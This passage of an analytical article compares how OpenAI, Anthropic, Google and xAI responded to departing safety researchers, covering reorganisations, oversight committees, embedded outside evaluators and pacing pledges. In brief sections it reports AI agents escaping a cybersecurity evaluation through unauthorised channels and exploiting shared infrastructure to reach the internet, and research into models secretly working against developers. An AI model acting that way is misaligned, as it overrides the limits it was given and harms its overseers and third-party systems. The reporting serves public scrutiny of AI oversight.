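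The history of the Superalignment team weakens the critics' point about budgets. The team had two senior leaders and a public pledge of compute, yet managers still routinely refused its requests for chips. Having a separate team did not protect the research, but it made the problem easier to see, because members could compare what they received with what OpenAI had promised. If the company had spread the same 25 people across ten teams, each person might have known only that a few of their own requests had been refused.

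A company could seat safety researchers with the people who build the models and also give one executive a published safety budget and the authority to delay a launch. In the statement, Chen addressed where the researchers will sit and said that safety staff will help shape launch decisions, but didn't say whether they can stop a launch. Outsiders could check whether safety staff are involved "earlier" if OpenAI published the date they first worked on each major model and the changes they obtained.

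Stan counted the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. The company therefore had some experience of integrating safety work with research by 2026. Its strongest evidence for the approach would be an example of a danger that integrated staff had caught early.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Within weeks of the merger, OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagreed about whether the company had closed another team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the newspaper's report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its planned initial public offering.

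An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its original story and wrote that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Constantin added that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

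Despite the argument over the word "disbanded", both accounts have different senior people in charge of biological and cyber risks. They differ on whether those people still belong to one team, which matters mainly because someone has to combine their findings.

An example had just occurred at OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and got onto the internet. A cyber specialist would study how skilful the attack was, while a self-improvement specialist might worry more that the models had compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Each could reasonably call the risk in their own field manageable even though the combined risk was not.

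Constantin's main criticism was that no single team now "holds the whole picture". By OpenAI's account, Jain does, because all the research leaders report to her. But she is also responsible for the company's other safety work, and OpenAI had appointed her head of safety systems only on an interim basis a month earlier. Losing a dedicated head of preparedness is therefore a real change, even if the team survives. OpenAI had filled that post earlier in 2026, and Altman had described the job as preparing for severe risks.

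The dispute also came amid many departures. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four people with safety or ethics roles who had left or announced they were leaving: Heidecke, Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams. It also cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation.

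Some of this turnover may have a more favourable explanation. OpenAI also replaced its chief revenue officer and lost other senior business executives that summer, and one of Axios' sources called the departures a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. That source was speaking about leadership in general and did not accuse any of the four of poor work. Even if all four had good reasons to leave, their successors had to learn their jobs while the company was investigating a serious failure of its safeguards.

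### What the Safety and Security Committee could stop

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee less than two weeks after it closed the Superalignment team. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) lists its four members as Altman, board chairman Bret Taylor, and directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. They were to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions for all of OpenAI's projects.

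Morris misleadingly described the committee as a new team with the same responsibilities as the old one. The Superalignment researchers ran experiments on how to control AI, whereas the committee's members reviewed the company's decisions. They could ask whether anyone was still running the experiments, but they could not take the place of the researchers who had run them.

OpenAI gave the committee a specific first task, so its promises are easier to judge than most of those in Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike.

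| Promise | By when | Who outside could check |
|---|---|---|
| The committee will evaluate and develop OpenAI's processes and safeguards | Within 90 days | Nobody directly |
| It will share its recommendations with the full board | At the end of the 90 days | Nobody directly |
| OpenAI will publish an update on the recommendations it adopts | After the board's review, with no date | Anyone |

OpenAI's promise of a public update had two limits. The company said it would report only on the recommendations it adopted, so readers would not learn which ones the board had turned down. It also reserved the right to leave out anything it thought inconsistent with safety and security. It is reasonable to withhold details that would help an attacker, but the company would decide what to withhold on these grounds.

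The committee's membership was a more serious weakness. The Information pointed out that its four members made up half of OpenAI's eight-person board. If they agreed, they needed only one more director for a majority when the full board reviewed their recommendations. This gave the committee influence but made the board's review less independent. As a member, Altman would also be judging safety decisions that he and his executives had made, and in disputes like the one with Leike, critics held him among those responsible.

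OpenAI changed this in September 2024, when it published the results of the review. Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who works on AI security, became its chair. Goldman reported that Kolter had joined the board only the month before. OpenAI also said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns.

The authority to delay is much stronger than the authority to recommend, but outsiders can't easily judge it. Suppose executives plan to launch a model in March and the committee makes them wait until May for more tests. If OpenAI announces the reason, readers learn that the committee is willing to use its authority. But executives who expect an objection may postpone the launch themselves, leaving the committee with no decision to announce. So if no vetoes are recorded, the committee could be weak, or executives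 could be taking it seriously enough to avoid a confrontation.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI shelved a new model over failed safety tests, which is good evidence that someone at the company could stop a release. But executives can cancel a launch on their own authority, so the decision isn't evidence that the committee stopped this one. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing, for each major model, whether the committee reviewed it, what changes the members asked for and whether the company made them before release.

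## How did Anthropic answer the resignations of 2026?

Anthropic said little about the two researchers who resigned with public warnings in 2026, Mrinank Sharma in February and Jacob Coxon in September. But four days after Coxon's post, chief executive Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Outsiders can track this promise more easily than the private reviews by OpenAI's board committee, because the evaluators may publish their findings.

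### Sharma's letter and the dropped pause pledge

Sharma resigned on 9 February. The complaint test barely applies to his case, because his letter named no specific failing and Anthropic's only known comment was about his rank.

In response to his remark about how hard it is to let values govern actions, Anthropic could have given examples of decisions in which its values had cost it money. Amodei later gave such a list to another critic, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, in an exchange that Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The list included delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these choices had been expensive, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them.

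Later in February Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped a pledge to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. The pledge was in the first version, from September 2023, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. The new version instead has "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that one company pausing while the others rush ahead does not make the world safer.

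There is no evidence that Sharma's resignation and the new policy affected each other. They came no more than three weeks apart, and a company presumably needs longer than that to rewrite its main safety policy, so the revision was probably under way before he left. He may have known about it and disliked it, or his reasons may have been entirely personal.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credited the company with announcing the change openly but thought it had broken promises that people relied on, which would make later promises harder to trust. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who advocated the change, thinks the specific commitments were the mistake and prefers aspirational goals. He has a point that a company can commit to the wrong thing when it knows little about future models. However, the pause pledge mattered only when pausing would put Anthropic at a disadvantage,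 most predictably by letting competitors get ahead, so if strong rivals are a good enough reason to drop the pledge, it never constrained the company much.

### Coxon's argument and his colleagues' posts

Coxon resigned in a post on X on 8 September and said he was leaving the AI industry. He accused both of his employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to Nolan, Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would.

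The Next Web pointed out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. He also argued that private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop AI of this kind. A company could respond to the complaint about pressure by changing its schedule or budget. The complaint about who decides is harder to satisfy, because even a very careful company would have to give someone else part of the decision.

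Anthropic did not immediately comment, but two of its research leads, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, agreed with parts of the post. Hubinger gave his risk estimate as his own, but wrote "we" when he admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He added that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that concern rises with seniority. He said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, which is close to Coxon's explanation. He also said researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

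Hubinger's assessment resembles Leike's concern in 2024 that OpenAI was not on course to solve these problems. Leike published his concern only after he had left, while Hubinger kept leading the work he was describing. That is a good sign of how freely some of Anthropic's staff can talk, though it does not help produce the missing plan.

### Amodei's September essay

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly and that safety work was falling further behind.

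Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported that two developments had finally convinced Amodei. One was the speed of progress since mid-year, which came partly from AI systems helping to build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and they call it full when AI does it without people. The other was the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei estimated that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more capable agents with the same flaws could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He admitted that similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic, partly because it had not filtered out all its faulty training environments.

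Amodei did not name Coxon in his essay. Infobae thought he didn't need to, because he repeated Coxon's account of the problem point by point and disagreed only about the solution. The timing and the overlap support reading the essay as a reply.

But much of its content was older than Coxon's post. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had called in June for a coordinated way for AI developers and governments to slow or pause development. The July letter from employees of AI companies, including senior executives, was already titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company was already preparing records in August to share with METR. Coxon may therefore have influenced when Amodei published and how he put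 his case, but probably not the basic plan.

| Part of the plan | Who must act | What Anthropic promised to do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Each company | Let them in and let them publish |
| Common standards and limits on the pace of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with help from the American government | Nothing |
| Agreements with authoritarian governments | Governments | Nothing |

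Competitors who agree to limit their products may break competition law, so Amodei wanted the US government to grant an exemption. He also proposed an international "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. He compared it to the Cold War treaties that limited nuclear missiles, and thought it was barely possible.

Only the part about evaluators does well on the promise test, because it commits Anthropic to specific actions and the evaluators can tell the public whether it has taken them. Amodei said the evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers, direct access to employees and permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. The company could remove sensitive information from their reports, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. As reported, the promise had no date or penalty.

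The next table applies the complaint test. It leaves out Coxon's criticism of OpenAI's staff, which was not Amodei's to answer.

| Coxon's complaint | Amodei's closest reply in September | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies are racing to self-improving superintelligence | The industry must slow down together | Partly answered |
| Anthropic races because it expects rivals to be less responsible | Common limits would weaken the reason to race | Partly answered |
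| Safety work is inadequate to the pressure on it | Safety work is falling further behind | Answered, by admission |
| Private companies should not decide alone | Outsiders may inspect and publish; governments should help set the pace | Partly answered |

### Is inspection a way of slowing down?

Infobae called the evaluators a serious measure that no other company had, but objected that letting others verify what Anthropic does is not the same as slowing down. In Amodei's plan, slowing down always depended on somebody else. The objection accurately describes the September essay. If evaluators found a dangerous flaw in a model during training, they could tell Anthropic and the public, but the training would continue unless Anthropic stopped it.

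Inspection could still help companies slow down together. If they agreed on a limit, each would want to know that the others were respecting it, and evaluators with inside access could tell them. Evaluators are therefore useful preparation for an agreement, though they do much less if none follows.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a stop or pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. He also believes a leading company can improve its rivals, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In his account, when Anthropic adopts a careful practice, recruits mention it as they turn down other employers, and those employers copy it to attract staff. He acknowledges that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also accelerates the whole field.

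Altman's response to the September essay is some evidence for this theory. He agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and pledged that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right", which does not commit xAI to anything.

Coxon would presumably answer that Anthropic keeps racing because it believes in leading responsibly. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, noted that Amodei thinks the Race to the Top can work from second place, so Anthropic has less need to lead than its strategy implies. He also wanted Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei said yes, his disagreement with people who want a pause would be mainly about whether countries and companies can coordinate. If he said no, he would have to defend continuing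 even with no rival to worry about.

Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why it would notice if it couldn't. This is a serious gap, because Amodei wrote that "we would stop" if the company ever stopped believing it could build AI safely. That sounds like the pledge Anthropic dropped in February, but with a looser condition. It depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe rather than on whether safeguards have kept up with the models, which an evaluator could investigate.

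Amodei's argument is also stronger against stopping than against slowing down. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A company that stopped for good would lose any such lead, but one that slowed down by a few weeks could keep most of it.

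### Who the evaluators at Anthropic are

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic would pay for the work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Anthropic later said that evaluators of frontier models should not depend on the company financially or operationally, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported. Accenture would struggle to meet that condition because of its business ties to Anthropic.

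The negotiations with evaluators were difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more open as they went on. On 14 October, METR publicly proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on their access.

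Anthropic announced its terms the next day in a post titled "An update on independent evaluators". It described three levels of access.

| Level | Who has it | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Material for one narrow question, currently the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
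| Middle | Nobody named | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly dispute |
| Highest | Six METR employees | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams do | Much the same as the middle level |

The six METR researchers have company computers and office space. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The researchers cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how Anthropic designs its models. Anthropic worries that the design details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it said it would generally try to share them when there was a real need. METR's other researchers cannot see the group's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something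 else.

These terms include most of what Amodei promised in September. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about its risks, incidents or practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, though it admitted the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners report to a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR has no such authority behind it.

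### What METR published about Anthropic

METR published two assessments of Anthropic that autumn, neither under the October terms. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined one part of the company's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change any conclusions. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR doubted the risk report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

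METR published the larger report, on the speed of Anthropic's progress, on 5 November. It had studied internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but warned that this percentage was very uncertain.

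The acceleration supports Coxon's claim that Anthropic was moving quickly towards self-improving AI. But the company's researchers still used their models mainly as assistants, and METR thought its index might exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify. The acceleration also does not show that Anthropic broke a promise, because most of the period METR measured came before the September essay, and Amodei had not then promised to slow down alone.

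Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. "We redacted a lot," co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said Anthropic did it because the details were commercially sensitive and would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. He also said the study had begun well before the embedded evaluators' work and was separate from it.

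McCandlish's reason is plausible, and at least one embarrassing conclusion was not redacted. METR wrote that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on most of the evidence. The October terms may do little to change this, because Anthropic also counts details of training and compute as commercially sensitive.

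METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, which helps its credibility. But it depends on AI companies for access and free use of their models, so a company that disliked its findings could make its work much harder.

Ajeya Cotra of METR also concluded from the report that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own Responsible Scaling Policy, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish had made a promise that outsiders can check, which was that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

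### OpenAI's version of the promise

OpenAI announced the agreements with its four outside assessors on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company wrote that they would receive access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Under that wording, the assessors could get less than the employee-level access Altman had pledged in September.

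| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments |
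| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings public |

Mowshowitz identified most of these limits in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomed the choice of assessors and thought their questions were worth asking, especially Apollo's. But he concluded that the access was "nothing like employee level". The assessors could not read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and none would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments.

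Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a test. Under the rule about conversations with staff, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then learn that something was missing, but not what the engineer had said. OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

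The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn saw the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. The three have an obvious quarrel with the company, but the published terms support their view. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reached the same conclusion, partly from the assessors' own announcements. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

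OpenAI's best defence is that it called these assessments a first phase. Altman's pledge, as reported, had no deadline, so the company could still honour it later. But OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that it and other AI companies signed in September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. That suggests it may now be judging itself by the accord, which is the weaker commitment.

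### What Anthropic did in November

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's record stock-market debut. He proposed principles for American AI law and listed steps Anthropic had already taken voluntarily. The table draws on Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

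| Action | How much | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Start pretraining the next model later | At least six weeks, from November to January | Smaller research projects continue |
| Wait before using a new frontier model to improve its successors | 14 days, as a trial | Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days |
| Move technical staff to safety and security work | Dozens moved, with more than 100 to follow | Anthropic controls their later assignments |
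| Restrict the computing clusters that train and run models | The most sensitive models | Other models are outside the rule |
| Find and fix internal security problems | More than 18,000 | Amodei gave a total, which does not reveal how serious they were |

The later training date and the waiting period directly slow Anthropic's own work, unlike inspection. They partly address Infobae's criticism of the September essay and show that the company could act alone. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks a substantial concession, given how close AI companies are to each other.

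The delay looks smaller beside METR's estimate. A company progressing at twice its earlier rate would still make almost 1.8 years of its earlier progress in a year when it stopped all work for six weeks. Anthropic did not stop all work. Amodei acknowledged in his notes that smaller research would recover some of the lost time, though by no means all of it, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported.

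The 14-day wait gives people some time to study a new model before it helps to build the next one. During that time, Anthropic may use the model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait. METR learned that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that pace, the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei wants for everyone could last until the next model was ready, so it would probably slow Anthropic far more than the 14-day wait the company is trying.

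These steps do better on the promise test than most company statements because they include numbers and dates. But the public can't see when a training run begins or which model a researcher is using. METR's team might be able to check, if its access covers those records. Anthropic also faces no penalty for breaking these commitments, and it decides for itself in January whether its safeguards are good enough. Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalise the steps over time, so for now the company could abandon the waiting period without breaking a written policy.

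The proposed law was the fullest answer to Coxon's complaint that private companies should not decide alone. It would require testing by government agencies or by organisations those agencies license, and would let authorities block the training or use of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. Earlier that autumn, critics had attacked a leaked draft bill from Anthropic because it would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei now wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz strongly agreed, but suspected that a determined company could game the required risk reports without much difficulty.

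### What remained undone in December 2026

By early December, neither company's embedded evaluators appeared to have published a report under the new terms. This was to be expected at OpenAI, where the agreements were only weeks old and Apollo's work alone was due to last four months. METR had been inside Anthropic since at least mid-October and was separately investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems.

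| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access like an employee's | Six people from METR, with some exclusions | Nobody |
| Freedom to publish | METR needs no approval; other evaluators have weaker rights | Differs between assessors |
| Next step an outsider can check | A report from METR's embedded team; the decision in January on pretraining | Apollo's two reports; an eight-week follow-up by Transluce in early 2027 |
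| Still unsettled | Standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding; permanent rules for the voluntary steps | The scope of METR's second assessment, on monitoring; any date for employee-level access |

Mowshowitz thought neither company had fully delivered employee-like access, because both had trade secrets to protect. OpenAI falls much further short. METR can study Anthropic's general practices, while OpenAI's assessors have separate, limited tasks.

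The parts of Amodei's plan that depended on others had progressed less. The White House had arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded, but it does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Hours after his November essay, Altman and Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. This was also a proposal for a future rule, and executives at both companies still decided when to start the next training run.

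## Why do companies sometimes dispute the account or say nothing?

Amodei's reply to Coxon was unusually detailed. Other companies have disputed a departing critic's account, sent reporters a few polite sentences, or not replied. In 2020 Google disputed that it had dismissed Timnit Gebru, and in 2024 OpenAI disputed Leopold Aschenbrenner's explanation of why it had dismissed him.

### Did Timnit Gebru resign from Google?

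Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, had written a paper with colleagues on the environmental and social harms of large language models. In November 2020 her manager's manager told her to retract it. On 2 December she said on Twitter that Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, had fired her over an email to colleagues. Dean wrote to staff the next morning that she had resigned. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints both emails in full.

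| | Gebru's account | Dean's account |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the paper | She told the publicity and policy staff before writing it, and in two months they only asked for updates | Reviewers got it a day before the deadline, although Google requires two weeks |
| Why Google blocked it | Managers ordered a retraction and would not let her see who had objected | It ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased |
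| How she left | Google fired her | She set conditions for staying, which Google refused |

Both accounts of the notice could be true, because telling a department about a planned paper is different from giving reviewers a finished draft. Dean's objections to the content are specific enough for other researchers to check against the paper. But authors can usually add missing references in a revision, and he did not explain why Google wanted a retraction instead, or why Gebru could not know who her reviewers were.

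Dean had some basis for saying that Gebru resigned. He said she wrote that she would leave and "work on an end date" unless Google met her conditions, which included naming everyone he had consulted. Her superiors treated this as a resignation, according to Columbia Journalism Review. But someone who offers to agree on a leaving date still has a job until then, and Google cut off her account at once. Google also told her, in a message NDTV quoted from her tweets, that parts of her email to colleagues were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". A company does not need to fault someone's conduct to accept her resignation, so the timing and the wording both favour Gebru's account.

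In the email at issue, Gebru told members of an email list for women and their allies at Google to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody held leaders accountable for the results. She suggested pressuring the leaders instead. Dean told staff that she had asked them to stop work on critical diversity programmes. He mentioned neither her alternative nor that Google had given the email as a reason for ending her employment.

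Dean later put his email to staff online, according to MIT Technology Review (2020), so it became Google's public case. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, who had founded the Ethical AI team. VentureBeat reported that she had investigated Gebru's dismissal and objected to how Google handled it.

### Why did OpenAI dismiss Leopold Aschenbrenner?

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, though it was unclear what information.

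In June Aschenbrenner gave his side to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked OpenAI what confidential information was left, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner thought the line was harmless because OpenAI had publicly given the Superalignment team four years to do its work. That defence is only partly convincing, because a public deadline for a research project suggests when a company expects AGI but does not reveal that the company is planning around a particular date.

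He also described an earlier conflict over a memo he wrote in 2023, which argued that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models or research secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and human resources gave him a formal warning for doing so. He said that when OpenAI fired him over the document, it told him he would have received only a warning if he had not already had one for the memo.

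According to Aschenbrenner, a company lawyer asked him about his views on AGI and whether he and his team were loyal to OpenAI. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* noted that he was one of the few employees who had not signed the letter calling for Altman's return in November 2023. He admitted that he had not always been diplomatic when raising security concerns.

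OpenAI denied that he lost his job because of his concerns. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told *The New York Times* that the company appreciated them and that "this did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's reprint of the newspaper's report, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of the claims he had since made about its work, but she did not specify which ones in the published remarks. NDTV reported that a spokesperson had given Business Insider a similar statement, which said the issues he raised with the board were not the reason for his separation.

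The *Times* report supports part of Aschenbrenner's story but does not establish why OpenAI fired him. Two people familiar with the incident said a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of the company's technology from an employee forum. The report also confirmed that Aschenbrenner wrote to the board about security after the breach.

The company's denial and his account could both be accurate. Suppose a firm warns an engineer for going around her managers to the board, then fires her for sharing a document without permission, because its policy is to dismiss people for a second offence. The firm can say that it fired her for breaking rules, not for her concerns about security, while she can say that she would still have her job if she had never taken those concerns to the board. To judge whether the firm punished her for speaking up, an outsider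 would need to know whether it also warned people who went around their managers about other subjects.

OpenAI made a similar statement in February 2026 about Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had fired her on the grounds that she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". Landymore reported in Futurism that OpenAI denied any link between her dismissal and the concerns she had raised. When it dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang that autumn, OpenAI again denied punishing anyone for raising concerns.

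A company would issue this denial whether or not it was true, so the denial alone should barely change a reader's opinion. Its repetition across the five cases doesn't prove retaliation either, because the cases differ and lawyers have good reason to reuse wording that has caused no trouble.

### Short replies to Hinton and Hitzig

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, Dean, then the company's chief scientist, again replied on its behalf, this time in five sentences. He praised Hinton's "foundational breakthroughs", said he would miss him, and wrote that Google remained committed to a responsible approach to AI. VentureBeat printed the whole statement. *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) left out the two warmest sentences, so Fortune's readers saw a more formal farewell than Dean had written.

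A short reply was reasonable here, since Hinton had no complaint about Google's conduct. According to WHDH, he tweeted that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, and that Google had "acted very responsibly". But he also thought companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. Dean did not address this, and wrote that Google was learning to understand emerging risks "while also innovating boldly", which is compatible with scaling up at any speed.

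Zoë Hitzig's essay about advertising in ChatGPT called for a fuller answer because she criticised a specific plan. OpenAI had published five principles for its advertisements, including that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that conversations would stay private. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow these principles but feared that later ones would not. Her reason, quoted by The Decoder, was that the company was building a business with strong incentives to override its own rules. She proposed funding free access in other ways, such as with income from business customers, and giving independent bodies real power over how the company uses people's data.

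After Hitzig repeated her warning on the BBC, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's pursuit of advertising was "always in support of" its mission to benefit humanity and of making AI more accessible, GMX reported. Under the complaint test, this is a partial answer at best, because it gives the purpose of the advertisements but doesn't address Hitzig's worry about what would happen when that purpose conflicted with revenue.

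OpenAI could have answered her by making the principles hard to change, for instance by promising a year's notice before weakening one. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, pointed out that the company describes its principles in the present tense and makes no commitment to maintain them. Altman's record somewhat supports her worry about drift. In 2024 he called advertising a "last resort", according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. By the week before her resignation, he was defending it as a way to keep ChatGPT free. That is a legitimate reason, since many people cannot afford a subscription, but it does not explain what would stop the principles from changing too.

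### What Musk said about xAI's departures

Two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, announced within a day of each other in February 2026 that they were leaving. Ba had led research and safety teams, according to Fortune (2026). Their departures meant that half of the company's twelve founders had left. xAI did not respond to CNN, but Musk posted on X that he had reorganised the company to "improve speed of execution" and that this had "required parting ways with some people".

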